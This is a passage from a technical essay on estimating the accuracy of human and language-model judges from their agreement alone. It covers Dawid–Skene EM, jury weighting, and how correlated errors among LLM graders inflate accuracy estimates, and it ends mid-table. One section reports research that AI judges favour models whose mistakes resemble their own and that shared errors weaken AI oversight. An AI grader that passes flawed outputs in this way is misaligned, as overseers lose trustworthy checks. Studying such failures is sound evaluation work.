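To see where the seventh equation comes from, let $d_j$ be the share of truly unacceptable answers that judge $j$ flags minus the share of acceptable answers that it flags. If $\pi$ is the prevalence of unacceptable answers, the covariance between two judges' flags (how much more often they flag the same answer than unrelated flags would coincide) is

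$$c_{jk} = \pi(1-\pi)\,d_j d_k$$

This has the same product form as before, with an extra factor that depends on the prevalence $\pi$. The three covariances and the three judges' overall flag rates are six quantities, which aren't enough to separate $\pi$ from the $d$'s. A seventh quantity, how often all three judges flag the same answer, determines $\pi$.

Walter and Irwig fitted this model to their three radiologists' readings for pleural thickening. The last column below gives each reader's score against the majority of the three, as if the majority were always correct.

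| Reader | False alarms | Missed cases | Missed cases, scored against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 35.6% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 25.1% | 15.8% |

Scoring the three readers against their majority vote makes them all look better than the model does, partly because each reader's vote helps determine the answer key. The simpler formula, with one accuracy per judge, gives 98%, 95% and 98%. The fuller model implies almost the same overall accuracies, but these figures don't show that readers may be missing a quarter or more of the cases.

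These estimates are imprecise. The model's estimated prevalence is 5.4%, or only about 90 of the 1,692 men, and the standard errors of the miss rates are 11, 17 and 12 percentage points. Reader 1's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 45%. An auditor of a support assistant that rarely gives bad answers would have the same difficulty, since even a large table may contain few bad answers.

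With three judges, a good fit isn't evidence that the model is right, because its seven unknowns can match the seven quantities exactly even if the judges' mistakes aren't independent. With four judges, the model has to match 15 quantities using nine unknowns, so the auditor can test it by comparing the predicted vote patterns with the real ones. Walter and Irwig caution that this test may have low power, and that a poor fit doesn't show which assumption failed.

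### Two judges in two populations

An auditor with only two judges can sometimes get the missing equations from a second group of items. Hui and Walter proposed this design in 1980, and Walter and Irwig describe its use with two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the tine, which doctors gave to people in two populations. Each population provides three observable quantities, for a total of six, and there are six unknowns: the four error rates of the two tests and the prevalence in each population.

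The firm could do this with two graders and two kinds of question. Suppose 10% of the assistant's answers about passwords and 40% of its answers about billing are unacceptable, though the auditor doesn't know this. Grader A flags 18% of the password answers and 42% of the billing answers, and grader B flags 16% and 34%. If each grader's label accuracies are the same for both topics, the higher flag rates for billing must come from a difference in prevalence. A's flag rate is 24 points higher for billing and B's is 18 points higher, so A's $d$ must be a third larger than B's. The auditor can then work out the remaining unknowns from how often both graders flag the same answer in each topic.

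This also shows why the prevalences have to differ. If they were equal, neither flag rate would change between populations, and the second population would add no information. If they were nearly equal, the auditor would be dividing one small, noisy difference by another.

The design also assumes that the graders' mistakes are independent within each topic and that each grader is as accurate on billing as on passwords. The second assumption seems doubtful if billing answers are also harder to grade, and harder topics are likely to have more bad answers. Walter and Irwig raise a similar concern about breast cancer screening, where error rates may change with age because breast tissue does. With six equations for six unknowns, there are none left over to test these assumptions. A third topic would help because it would give nine equations for seven unknowns.

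*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies the design to machine-learning classifiers, including ones that receive data as a continuous stream.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

With more judges and more labels, solving the equations by hand becomes impractical. Dawid and Skene instead search for the error rates under which the observed votes would have been most likely. Their model gives each judge an error matrix, where $\theta_{jk\ell}$ is the probability that judge $j$ assigns label $\ell$ to an item whose correct label is $k$. It assumes conditional independence. The algorithm, called expectation–maximisation or EM, alternates between guessing the answer key and grading the judges:

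1. For each item $i$, start with a rough probability $\gamma_{ik}$ that its correct label is $k$, for example the share of judges who voted for $k$.
2. Treat these probabilities as a fractional answer key. The prevalence $\pi_k$ is the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over all items, and each judge's error rates are weighted counts:

$$\theta_{jk\ell} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}=\ell}\gamma_{ik}}{\sum_i \gamma_{ik}}$$

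3. Use the new error rates to update the key. By Bayes' rule, $\gamma_{ik}$ is proportional to $\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{jk x_{ij}}$, the prevalence of label $k$ times the probability that the judges would vote as they did if $k$ were correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The radiologists' published vote counts are small enough that you can follow this by hand. On the first pass, if only one of the three readers called a man positive, he counts as one third of a case. The table shows the estimated share of true cases that each reader caught.

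| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 65% | 72% | 63% |
| Second pass | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| Final estimate | 77% | 64% | 75% |

Reader 2 called 116 men positive, but neither of the other readers agreed with him on 59 of them. He seems the best at first because the others called only 88 and 85 men positive. As the algorithm lowers the probability that those 59 men have thickening, it also lowers its estimate of the share of true cases he finds, which lowers the probability further. A majority vote would treat a man whom only reader 1 called positive the same as a man whom only reader 2 called positive, but the final estimates give the first man a 27% chance of being a true case and the second a 6% chance.

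In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and one rated every patient three times. Each anaesthetist has 12 error rates, so the model has 60 unknown error rates plus three unknown prevalences. There are 5,120 possible combinations of ratings, and most will never occur in a study of realistic size. Walter and Irwig warn that the estimates are likely to be "very unstable" unless the sample is very large. Dawid and Skene checked for instability by removing observers and patients and seeing how much the results changed.

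Dawid and Skene described EM as a "slow but sure" way to find the most likely error rates. But Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, point out that it often stops at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so the result depends on the starting guess. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, add that it often returns error rates of exactly 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's original results. A judge that made no mistakes of some kind in a small sample may still make them on other items.

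Pullin and colleagues' software adds a prior, a mild initial belief about the judges. By default, the prior has roughly the weight of eight extra ratings for each correct label, with 60% of them right. It keeps the estimates away from 0 and 1 and favours the solution in which judges are better than chance over the opposite one, in which they are worse.

Researchers now fit the same model to labels from language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when there are at least three raters and kappa is below 0.6. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses it with only two language-model classifiers, too few for the votes alone to determine their error rates. The study starts the algorithm from 400 human-labeled examples and adds a prior that favours accurate classifiers. This can be reasonable,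 but the resulting error rates depend heavily on the human labels and the prior, and agreement between the two classifiers can't confirm them.

### Methods for larger panels

A panel of ten judges has 45 pairs, far more than are needed to estimate the judges' ten edges. Several methods use the extra pairs, and all build on the product formula.

Platanios and colleagues' agreement equations are written in terms of errors. If judges $j$ and $k$ have error rates $e_j$ and $e_k$, and are both wrong on a share $e_{jk}$ of items, then

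$$a_{jk} = 1 - e_j - e_k + 2e_{jk}$$

This equation always holds for two labels, because two judges who are both wrong give the same label, and subtracting both error rates removes those cases twice. It becomes useful once the auditor can determine $e_{jk}$. If the judges' errors are assumed to be independent, then $e_{jk} = e_j e_k$, and the equation reduces to the formula at the start of this section. With three or more judges, the auditor can then solve for the error rates, choosing the ones that fit best if no set satisfies every equation exactly. This gives one overall error rate per judge, though the mirror solution again fits equally well.

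A later paper by Platanios, Poon and colleagues, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), adds logical constraints between questions. For example, if a grader marks an answer both "fully correct" and "contains a factual error", at least one of those marks must be wrong, and the auditor can see this without a second grader. The method also assumes that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree. On four data sets, its estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracies.

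Parisi and colleagues use the covariances instead, so their method allows a judge to have different accuracies on the two labels. They measure a judge by its balanced accuracy, the average of those two accuracies. If $b_j$ is judge $j$'s balanced accuracy, then $2b_j - 1$ is the $d_j$ defined above, and each covariance is again a product of one number per judge and a shared factor for the prevalence. A table of such products has rank one, so they can recover the judges' numbers from its leading eigenvector. Each judge's covariance with itself doesn't follow this pattern, so they estimate those entries from the others.

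The method assumes that the judges' errors are independent, that the items are a random sample and that, for instance, most judges are better than chance. It ranks the judges but doesn't give their accuracies, because the shared factor is unknown. For the three radiologists, the covariances show that reader 1's $d$ is 1.24 times reader 2's, but not whether the two values are 0.75 and 0.61 or 0.90 and 0.73. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) obtains the accuracies by also using how triples of judges vote together, much as the seventh equation did for three judges.

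Weak supervision uses the same mathematics to produce training data. In Snorkel, a system developed at Stanford University, programmers write many rough labeling rules, such as "mark an email as spam if it mentions a prize". A label model estimates how accurate each rule is and combines the votes into a probability for each item, and the programmers then train an ordinary classifier on those probabilities. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) describes a label model that works on three rules at a time. It codes the labels as +1 and −1, so the average product of two rules' votes is $2a-1$ and the average product of a rule's vote and the correct label is $2p-1$. The equations are then the same as those for the three graders, and they also assume that each rule is equally accurate on both labels. According to the paper, if the rules in a triple aren't conditionally independent,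 the estimates contain an error that estimates from labeled data don't have.

### A jury of nine language models

In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (October 2026), Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues tested how well this works on nine small language models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models answered 1,560 questions: 600 on science, 600 that asked for the most sensible continuation of a passage, 240 on subjects such as law and biology, and 120 arithmetic word problems. All but the arithmetic problems were multiple choice with four options. The strongest model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, got 75.0% right. The weakest got 24.4% and did about as well as guessing on the multiple-choice questions.

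The statistical model is a simplified version of Dawid and Skene's. Each language model has a single reliability $r$, the probability of giving the correct answer, and when it is wrong it is equally likely to choose any of the other candidates. EM estimates the reliabilities from the answers alone. A model's vote then has a weight of

$$w = \log\frac{r\,m}{1-r}$$

where $m$ is the number of wrong candidates. A model that does no better than guessing gets a weight of zero, and a model that does worse gets a negative one. The weakest model in the panel had an estimated reliability of 0.23, so its support counted slightly against an answer.

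Rozza and colleagues also asked each model every question eight times and divided its vote in proportion to its answers. If a model answered B six times and C twice, B received three quarters of its vote. They estimated the reliabilities on half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other half, then averaged the results over ten such divisions of the questions.

| Method | Uses correct answers? | Accuracy |
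|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | no | 63.0% |
| Split votes, equal weights | no | 71.4% |
| Jury, one answer per model | no | 72.3% |
| Best single model | to choose the model | 75.0% |
| Split votes, weights based on correct answers | yes | 76.2% |
| Jury, split votes | no | 76.9% |

The last two rows combine the same votes with the same rule, but one takes the reliabilities from marked questions and the other infers them from agreement. The jury was 0.6 points ahead, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +2.0 that accounts for the uncertainty from refitting both methods. So Rozza and colleagues found no significant gain from using correct answers to set the weights, though they note that this doesn't prove the two methods equally good.

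The jury beat the best single model, Qwen, by 2.0 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.6. About four fifths of that gain came from the 120 arithmetic problems, where Qwen was fairly weak and a smaller model, OLMo, was the best in the panel. On the science and continuation questions, which make up three quarters of the test, the jury and Qwen scored within a few tenths of a point of each other. The gain also depended on asking each model repeatedly, since the jury did worse than Qwen alone when each model gave only one answer.

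Rozza and colleagues repeated the comparison on all 246 possible panels of three, five or seven of the nine models. The jury matched or beat the panel's best model in 82% of the three-model panels, 96% of the five-model panels and all of the seven-model panels. These panels have many models in common, so the result is weak evidence of how a different set of models would do.

### Why a third answer option helps

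Rozza and colleagues also prove that the mirror solution disappears when there are three or more answer options, provided the judges follow the paper's model. With two options, three judges who are always wrong have only one wrong answer to choose, so they always agree, just as perfect judges do. With four options, if they pick among the three wrong answers at random, all three choose the same one only a ninth of the time.

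The proof turns this into a formula. For a question with $K$ options, record each judge's vote as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and subtract $1/K$ from every entry. Multiply two judges' entries, add up over the options and average over the questions to get $S_{ij}$. Doing the same with three judges gives $T_{ijk}$. Then the reliability of judge $k$ is

$$r_k = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K-2}\cdot\frac{T_{ijk}}{S_{ij}}$$

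Both $S$ and $T$ can be computed from unlabeled votes. If all three judges switched from better to worse than chance, $T$ would change sign but $S$ would not, so the sign of $T$ distinguishes the two cases. The formula fails with two options because $K-2$ is zero and so is $T$. The result requires at least three judges whose reliability differs from $1/K$, but none of them has to be better than chance, so the auditor no longer has to assume that the majority is competent.

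However, the estimate now relies instead on the strong assumption that wrong answers are spread evenly. Multiple-choice questions often have one wrong option that is more tempting than the others. When two of the nine models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

A second difficulty is that EM may not find the right solution even if the votes determine it. With one answer per model, Rozza and colleagues found another solution on every split that explained the votes better than the one they report but got only about 9% of the questions right. This solution gives the strongest models very low reliabilities and so counts their votes against them. EM never reached it when starting from reliabilities of 60%, but always did when starting from 30%. If the statistical model were correct, the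 true reliabilities should explain this many votes about as well as any others could, so the better fit of such an inaccurate solution suggests that the model is wrong in a way that matters. In practice, starting from 60% brings back some of the optimism that the proof had made unnecessary.

An auditor can often detect such a collapse without an answer key. In one version of the experiment, which gave a model's eight answers the weight of one, 58 of the 84 three-model panels collapsed, with an average accuracy of 15.8%. On one split, the collapsed panels agreed with the most popular answer on 17% of questions, compared with 67% for the others. An alarm set at 40% agreement would have caught 54 of the 58 collapsed panels, with two false alarms among the other 26. No panel collapsed when all eight answers counted in full and EM started from 60%.

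### Combining answers and grading judges

The jury study shows that agreement can be enough to combine answers well, but it doesn't follow that agreement is enough to estimate each judge's accuracy. Suppose the three graders have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If both labels are equally common, the best weights for their votes are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. The two weaker graders have a combined weight of 2.24, just enough to outvote the strongest, so the best weighted vote always gives the same result as a simple majority. Someone who wrongly believed that all three were 95% accurate would weight them equally and get that same result.

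Rozza and colleagues saw this when they tested two other methods, both by Ai and colleagues, that estimate accuracies without labels. Each ranked the nine language models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between estimated and true accuracy. But both overestimated every model's accuracy, one by 14 percentage points on average and the other by 10. The overestimates hardly affect which votes to trust most, and both methods answered questions about as well as the jury did with one answer per model. But they would be a serious problem for a firm that requires 90% accuracy, because a grader that is really 80% accurate would pass.

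Rozza and colleagues say that the jury's reliabilities hold only "according to this model" and need not equal the true probabilities of being correct. The jury's confidence in its answers averaged 99.1%, but only 76.9% of them were right. Someone who used these confidence scores to decide which answers to send to a human reviewer would send almost none.

Much recent work on language-model judges uses agreement for purposes other than estimating accuracy. In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use it to decide which grading criteria to keep. They count how often all the judges agree on each criterion and drop the criteria with low agreement, without using any human labels. On one benchmark, this raised the kappa between the judges' verdicts and human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743. We would expect some increase, because the method removes the criteria that judges find hardest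 to apply. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a criterion can be easy to apply consistently even if experts would not endorse it, and that the method doesn't help with only two judges.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), also from October, fits Dawid and Skene's model to the verdicts of language-model judges to measure how uncertain each verdict is. It resolves the mirror problem by choosing the version that agrees better with the majority vote, although its uncertainty measure would be the same either way. The measure is therefore robust to one of this section's assumptions, but it can't detect a panel that has everything backwards.

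*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that language models make many of the same mistakes because they share training data, architectures and prompts. All of the accuracy estimates above treat agreement on these shared mistakes as a sign that the judges are right. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes a method that addresses this problem, CARE (Zhao et al., 2025), which estimates judges' biases and the correlations between them without labels.

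## What happens when the judges make the same mistakes?

Suppose that 10% of the support assistant's answers are based on an outdated refund policy, and that the three graders from the previous section all treat that policy as current. They therefore give each of these answers the same wrong grade. On the other 90%, their accuracies are still 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and they make their mistakes independently.

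The shared mistakes cut each grader's accuracy by a tenth. They also make the graders agree more often, because all three always agree about the refund answers. Graders 1 and 2 used to agree on 74% of answers and now agree on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.74 = 76.6%. The other two pairs go from 66% to 69.4% and from 62% to 65.8%. The formula for three independent judges then gives these estimates:

| | Accuracy without the refund answers | True accuracy | Estimate from agreement |
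|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.904 |
| Grader 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.829 |
| Grader 3 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.740 |

Every judge has become less accurate, yet every estimated accuracy has gone up. The estimates don't look suspicious, and with only three judges there are no spare equations to check them against. The auditor would also trust unanimous grades too much, because the estimated accuracies imply that these grades are right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 81%.

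A simple formula shows how large the error can get. Suppose that all the judges have the same accuracy $p$ on both labels, and let $\phi$ be the correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The judges then agree on a share $1 - 2p(1-p)(1-\phi)$ of items, and an estimator that assumes independence returns an accuracy $\hat p$ that satisfies

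$$(2\hat p - 1)^2 = (2p-1)^2 + 4p(1-p)\,\phi$$

The last term is what the judges' shared mistakes add. With $\phi = 0.39$, judges that are 90% accurate appear to be 94% accurate, those that are 68% accurate appear to be 84% accurate, and those that are right only half the time appear to be 81% accurate. Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't correct the overestimate, because ten of them would have 45 equal pairwise agreement rates, and ten more accurate judges with independent mistakes could produce the same 45 rates.

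### Nine judges, two votes

The value of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three natural language inference datasets. In two of the datasets, the judge decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labeled each of these items, and Kohli used the majority label as the answer key. The models also judged 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers.

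To express the correlation as a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average error correlation over all pairs. Averaging $k$ independent measurements divides the variance by $k$. If the measurements are correlated, the variance falls only by the smaller factor $k_{\text{eff}}$, the effective number of votes. On the main dataset, MNLI, $\bar\phi$ was 0.391, so nine judges gave 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise the effective number of votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

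| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

For the last column, Kohli simulated nine judges with the same error rates as the real ones but with independent mistakes. He used separate error rates for easy, medium and hard items, measuring difficulty by how much people disagreed. The prediction therefore already accounts for all the judges doing worse on hard items. This effect explained only 7% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten difficulty levels instead of three.

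Dawid and Skene's algorithm did slightly worse than a majority vote on MNLI and better only on AlphaNLI. The single best judge beat the panel on three of the four datasets, but identifying that judge requires an answer key.

Judges can have correlated errors without violating conditional independence, for example because they are all lenient. If two graders each pass 95% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, and 20% of the answers are bad, both make most of their mistakes on bad answers. Their error correlation is then 0.36 even if their mistakes are independent within each label. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, points out that Platanios and colleagues' solution for independent judges multiplies overall error rates, which is generally valid only within a label. Kohli repeated his calculation separately for each correct label and still found only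 1.85 to 2.40 effective votes, so leniency doesn't explain his result.

Mistakes in the answer key can also make judges' errors look correlated. Suppose each item has two possible labels, and two judges are each 90% accurate and make independent mistakes, but the key is wrong on 10% of items. On most of those items, both judges are right but appear wrong. The correlation between their apparent errors is 0.39, the same as Kohli's average.

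Kohli's answer key is debatable in places. All nine models disagreed with it on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those were in the third of the dataset where annotators disagreed most. On average, 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer to those 51 items. But the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, so errors in the key can't fully explain why that number is so low.

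### Attempts to make the judges more independent

Kohli tried several simple changes on MNLI. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the models' answers all left the panel at 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) lowered the number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Using only the best judge from each of the seven families also failed, with 1.93 effective votes. The smaller panel accounts for some of the fall, since seven judges with the original average correlation would have had 2.09. The rest comes from the choice of judges, because the best models from different families tend to fail on the same hard items. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and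 Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for models from different companies. So a firm that buys judges from three different suppliers shouldn't assume that their judgments are independent.

Extra judges can make the majority vote less accurate. When Kohli removed Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, the majority vote became 1.3 points more accurate. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone improved the vote at least slightly.

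### Sending only split votes to people

A firm with a panel of graders might save effort by asking people to review only the answers on which the graders disagree. Kohli's MNLI results show how this would work out:

| Panel's vote | Items | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 319 | 290 | 29 |
| Split | 681 | 430 | 251 |
| Total | 1,000 | 720 | 280 |

People would review 681 of the 1,000 items. If they corrected every mistake they saw, 29 of the panel's 280 errors would remain, because all nine judges agreed on those wrong grades. Reviewing 681 items at random would have caught only about 191 errors, so disagreement helps locate errors. But the policy saves less than a third of the work. At the same rates, the firm with 5,000 answers a day would spend 170 hours on review each day instead of 250 and would still miss 145 wrong grades.

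If the judges' mistakes were independent, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about 0.02% of the time, and the firm would have good reason to skip checking those answers. The actual rate was 9.1%. It could have been higher with only two labels, because nine judges who are all wrong would then always agree. On 22 further items, all nine judges were wrong but split between the two wrong labels, so the policy would send those items to a person.

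These figures also assume a reviewer who always matches the majority of 100 people. A single reviewer wouldn't, least of all on contested items.

Kohli recommends reporting the effective number of votes for every panel and treating results with caution when it is less than half the number of judges. An auditor without an answer key can't follow this advice, because the formula needs the correlation between the judges' errors, and the table shows only their votes. The correlation between votes can't be used instead, because even perfect judges' votes are correlated, since they all give the correct label. The auditor could measure the panel on a public dataset that has a key and assume the result also applies to the firm's answers. This may be reasonable as a rough guide, since the effective number of votes stayed between 1.9 and 2.5 in all Kohli's tests of the full panel, but confirming it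 would require checking some of the firm's answers.

### Thirty-two newer judges

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a panel of 32 mostly newer models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same three kinds of inference task. By Kohli's formula, the panel had 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes on the three tasks, slightly fewer than his nine judges had. A somewhat different panel of 32 had 1.68 effective votes on a fourth task, judging whether online comments were toxic.

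Li and colleagues argue that the effective number depends on what the votes are for, and they calculate it in two other ways as well:

| Basis of comparison | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors against the majority label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Closeness to the split of human opinion | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Variety of the judges' deviations | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

Scoring against a single correct label loses some information. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels, a vote for the second label and a vote for the third both count as the same error. The middle row instead compares the panel's vote shares with the human shares. If $h_i$ lists the human shares for item $i$ and $\bar p_i$ the panel's, the panel's error is the average squared distance

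$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert \bar p_i - h_i \rVert^2$$

The labels of $m$ randomly chosen people would have an expected error of $J/m$, where $J$ is the average of $1 - \lVert h_i \rVert^2$ and is larger when people disagree more. Setting this equal to $\mathcal{E}$ gives $m = J/\mathcal{E}$. By this measure, the vote shares of all 32 models on MNLI were about as close to human opinion as the vote shares of 2.3 randomly chosen people would be.

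The bottom row gives the number of random people whose deviations from the human shares would be as varied as the judges'. Its numbers are higher because it ignores how large the deviations are and whether they cancel out in the average. Between 34% and 44% of the variation in the judges' deviations was shared across the panel, so averaging didn't remove it. A firm that needs one verdict per answer should therefore look at the top row, and one that wants to know how divided its customers would be should look at the middle row. A high number in the bottom row doesn't guarantee that the panel will do either job well.

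More judges of the same kind would add very little. Li and colleagues extrapolate that even an unlimited number would raise the middle row only to 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66.

Changing which models are on the panel helped more. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges on each of the four tasks and replaced at most two of them. In all eight cases, they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and scored 25% to 56% higher on variety. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Several top models made the same mistakes, so a weaker model that made different ones was more useful than another strong model.

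These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Li and colleagues used the same 1,000 items to pick each panel from several thousand candidates and to score it, so some of the chosen panels will have scored well partly by luck. The method also needs human labels, so an auditor would have to choose the panel on labeled items and hope that it stays varied on others.

Reordering the answer options was less promising. Li and colleagues took one judge at a time and replaced its answers with those it gave when the options were in a different order. Random changes would on average have made that judge's deviations less like the other judges', but in 37 of 91 cases they became more alike.

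### Why separate models err together

Language models learn from much of the same text, and companies train them in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers. Accurate models may fail on the same questions because they get only the hard ones wrong, but that wouldn't explain why they choose the same wrong answers.

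In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more models' mistakes overlap than you would expect from their accuracies. The overlap grew as models became more capable. Judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The firm's graders may likewise share mistakes with the assistant as well as with each other. For example, if the assistant relies on the old refund policy, any grader that learned the same policy will pass its answer.

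The instructions can also cause judges to agree. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six models grade AI agents that call software tools in several steps. A program compared each agent's calls with a verified solution and scored four aspects, such as whether the agent chose the right tools and used them in the right order. The judges scored the same four aspects as 0, 0.5 or 1, once with the solution and once without it.

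Pairs of judges gave the same score 79.1% of the time when they had the solution and 92.6% of the time when they didn't. Average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose without the solution, from 0.42 to 0.56. Yet on hard tasks, the judges' scores were on average further from the program's without the solution, for each of the five models they graded. Verma and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the prompt rather than to real consensus. Judges without a solution to compare against had instructions to give full marks by default, so they mostly did.

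Verma and colleagues then changed the default to half marks. On hard tasks, the judges' scores for the two weakest agents moved 4.1 and 5.6 points closer to the program's, but their scores for the three strongest agents moved at most one point closer. The judges' errors therefore came partly from the prompt and partly from trouble with the tasks themselves. Averaging all six judges' scores worked no better than using the best judge alone.

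The judges lost the information they most needed, and their agreement rose by 13 points. This is worrying because any method that estimates accuracy from agreement and assumes independence would have given these judges a higher accuracy estimate. A firm that uses one prompt for all its graders could have the same problem, but it can at least test for it by rewriting the default and checking whether the grades change.

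### Modelling the dependence

Since independence is the assumption that fails, the obvious remedy is to replace it. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* borrows a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Let $x_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ flags an item and 0 if not. For items whose correct label is $y$, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

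$$\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} x_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} x_j x_k\Big)$$

Each $h$ describes how readily one judge flags items. Each $W$ describes a pair of judges and is positive if they flag items together more often than their separate tendencies would produce. If every $W$ is zero, the model reduces to conditional independence. The algorithm estimates these numbers from unlabeled votes with a version of Dawid and Skene's EM procedure.

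If the $W$ values are the same for both labels, the best way to combine the votes is still a weighted vote, but the weights and threshold can differ from those that would be best if the judges were independent. If the $W$ values depend on the label, the amount of agreement among the judges also helps to identify the label. In an extreme case from the paper, every judge flags half of the toxic comments and half of the harmless ones, so a single judge's vote gives no information about whether a comment is toxic. But the judges split about evenly on each harmless comment, while most of them vote the same way on each toxic one. With enough judges, one can therefore classify nearly every comment correctly by checking whether the votes are lopsided in either direction. A method that assumes the judges are independent can't use this pattern and gets no information from the same votes.

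The paper tests ten language models as judges on three tasks, with the following accuracies for the combined verdicts:

| Task | Simple majority | Weights assuming independence | Ising, same $W$ for both labels | Ising, separate $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage to a question | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Correctness of a summary | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

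Gains of six to ten points over independent weights are much larger than any Kohli achieved by reweighting. Some of the improvement may come from moving the threshold. About half of the summaries were correct and the majority vote was right only 56% of the time, which suggests that most judges lean heavily towards one verdict. A better threshold would partly correct this. On Kohli's data, even weights that used both the answer key and the error correlations raised accuracy over a majority vote by only 0.4 to 1.4 points on three datasets, and lowered it by 2.5 points on the fourth.

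The test also measures how good the combined verdicts are. An auditor wants each judge's accuracy, and the test doesn't check whether the model recovers it. The paper acknowledges that there is no proof yet that the fitting procedure finds the right parameters, and suggests checking the result on a small labeled set.

CARE, Zhao and colleagues' method from the previous section, assumes that two kinds of hidden factor influence the judges' scores: the true quality of the answer and influences that the judges share, such as a taste for long answers. According to Kohli, it has reduced errors in combined scores by up to 25%. He doubts that it could do much for a panel with two effective votes, but he didn't test it on his own panel. The method also has to identify which hidden factor is quality. If all the judges favor long answers more strongly than correct ones, length will explain more of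 their agreement than correctness does.

Rozza and colleagues also tried extending their jury model so that some questions contain a "lure", a wrong answer that attracts a whole group of models, but they kept the independent version as their default.

### Models that fit equally well

Medical statisticians had found a deeper problem with such remedies years earlier. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models for Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) compared different explanations of why diagnostic tests err on the same patients. In one, how easy the disease is to detect varies by degrees from patient to patient, which affects every test. In another, some patients are such clear cases that every test gets them right, and the tests make independent mistakes on the rest. Albert and Dodd showed that with a small number of tests, both models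 can fit the results almost equally well yet imply different error rates and a different prevalence, so the usual statistical comparisons may be unable to show which model is right.

The refund example has the same problem in an exact form. Three different stories produce the same agreement rates of 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%:

| Explanation | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
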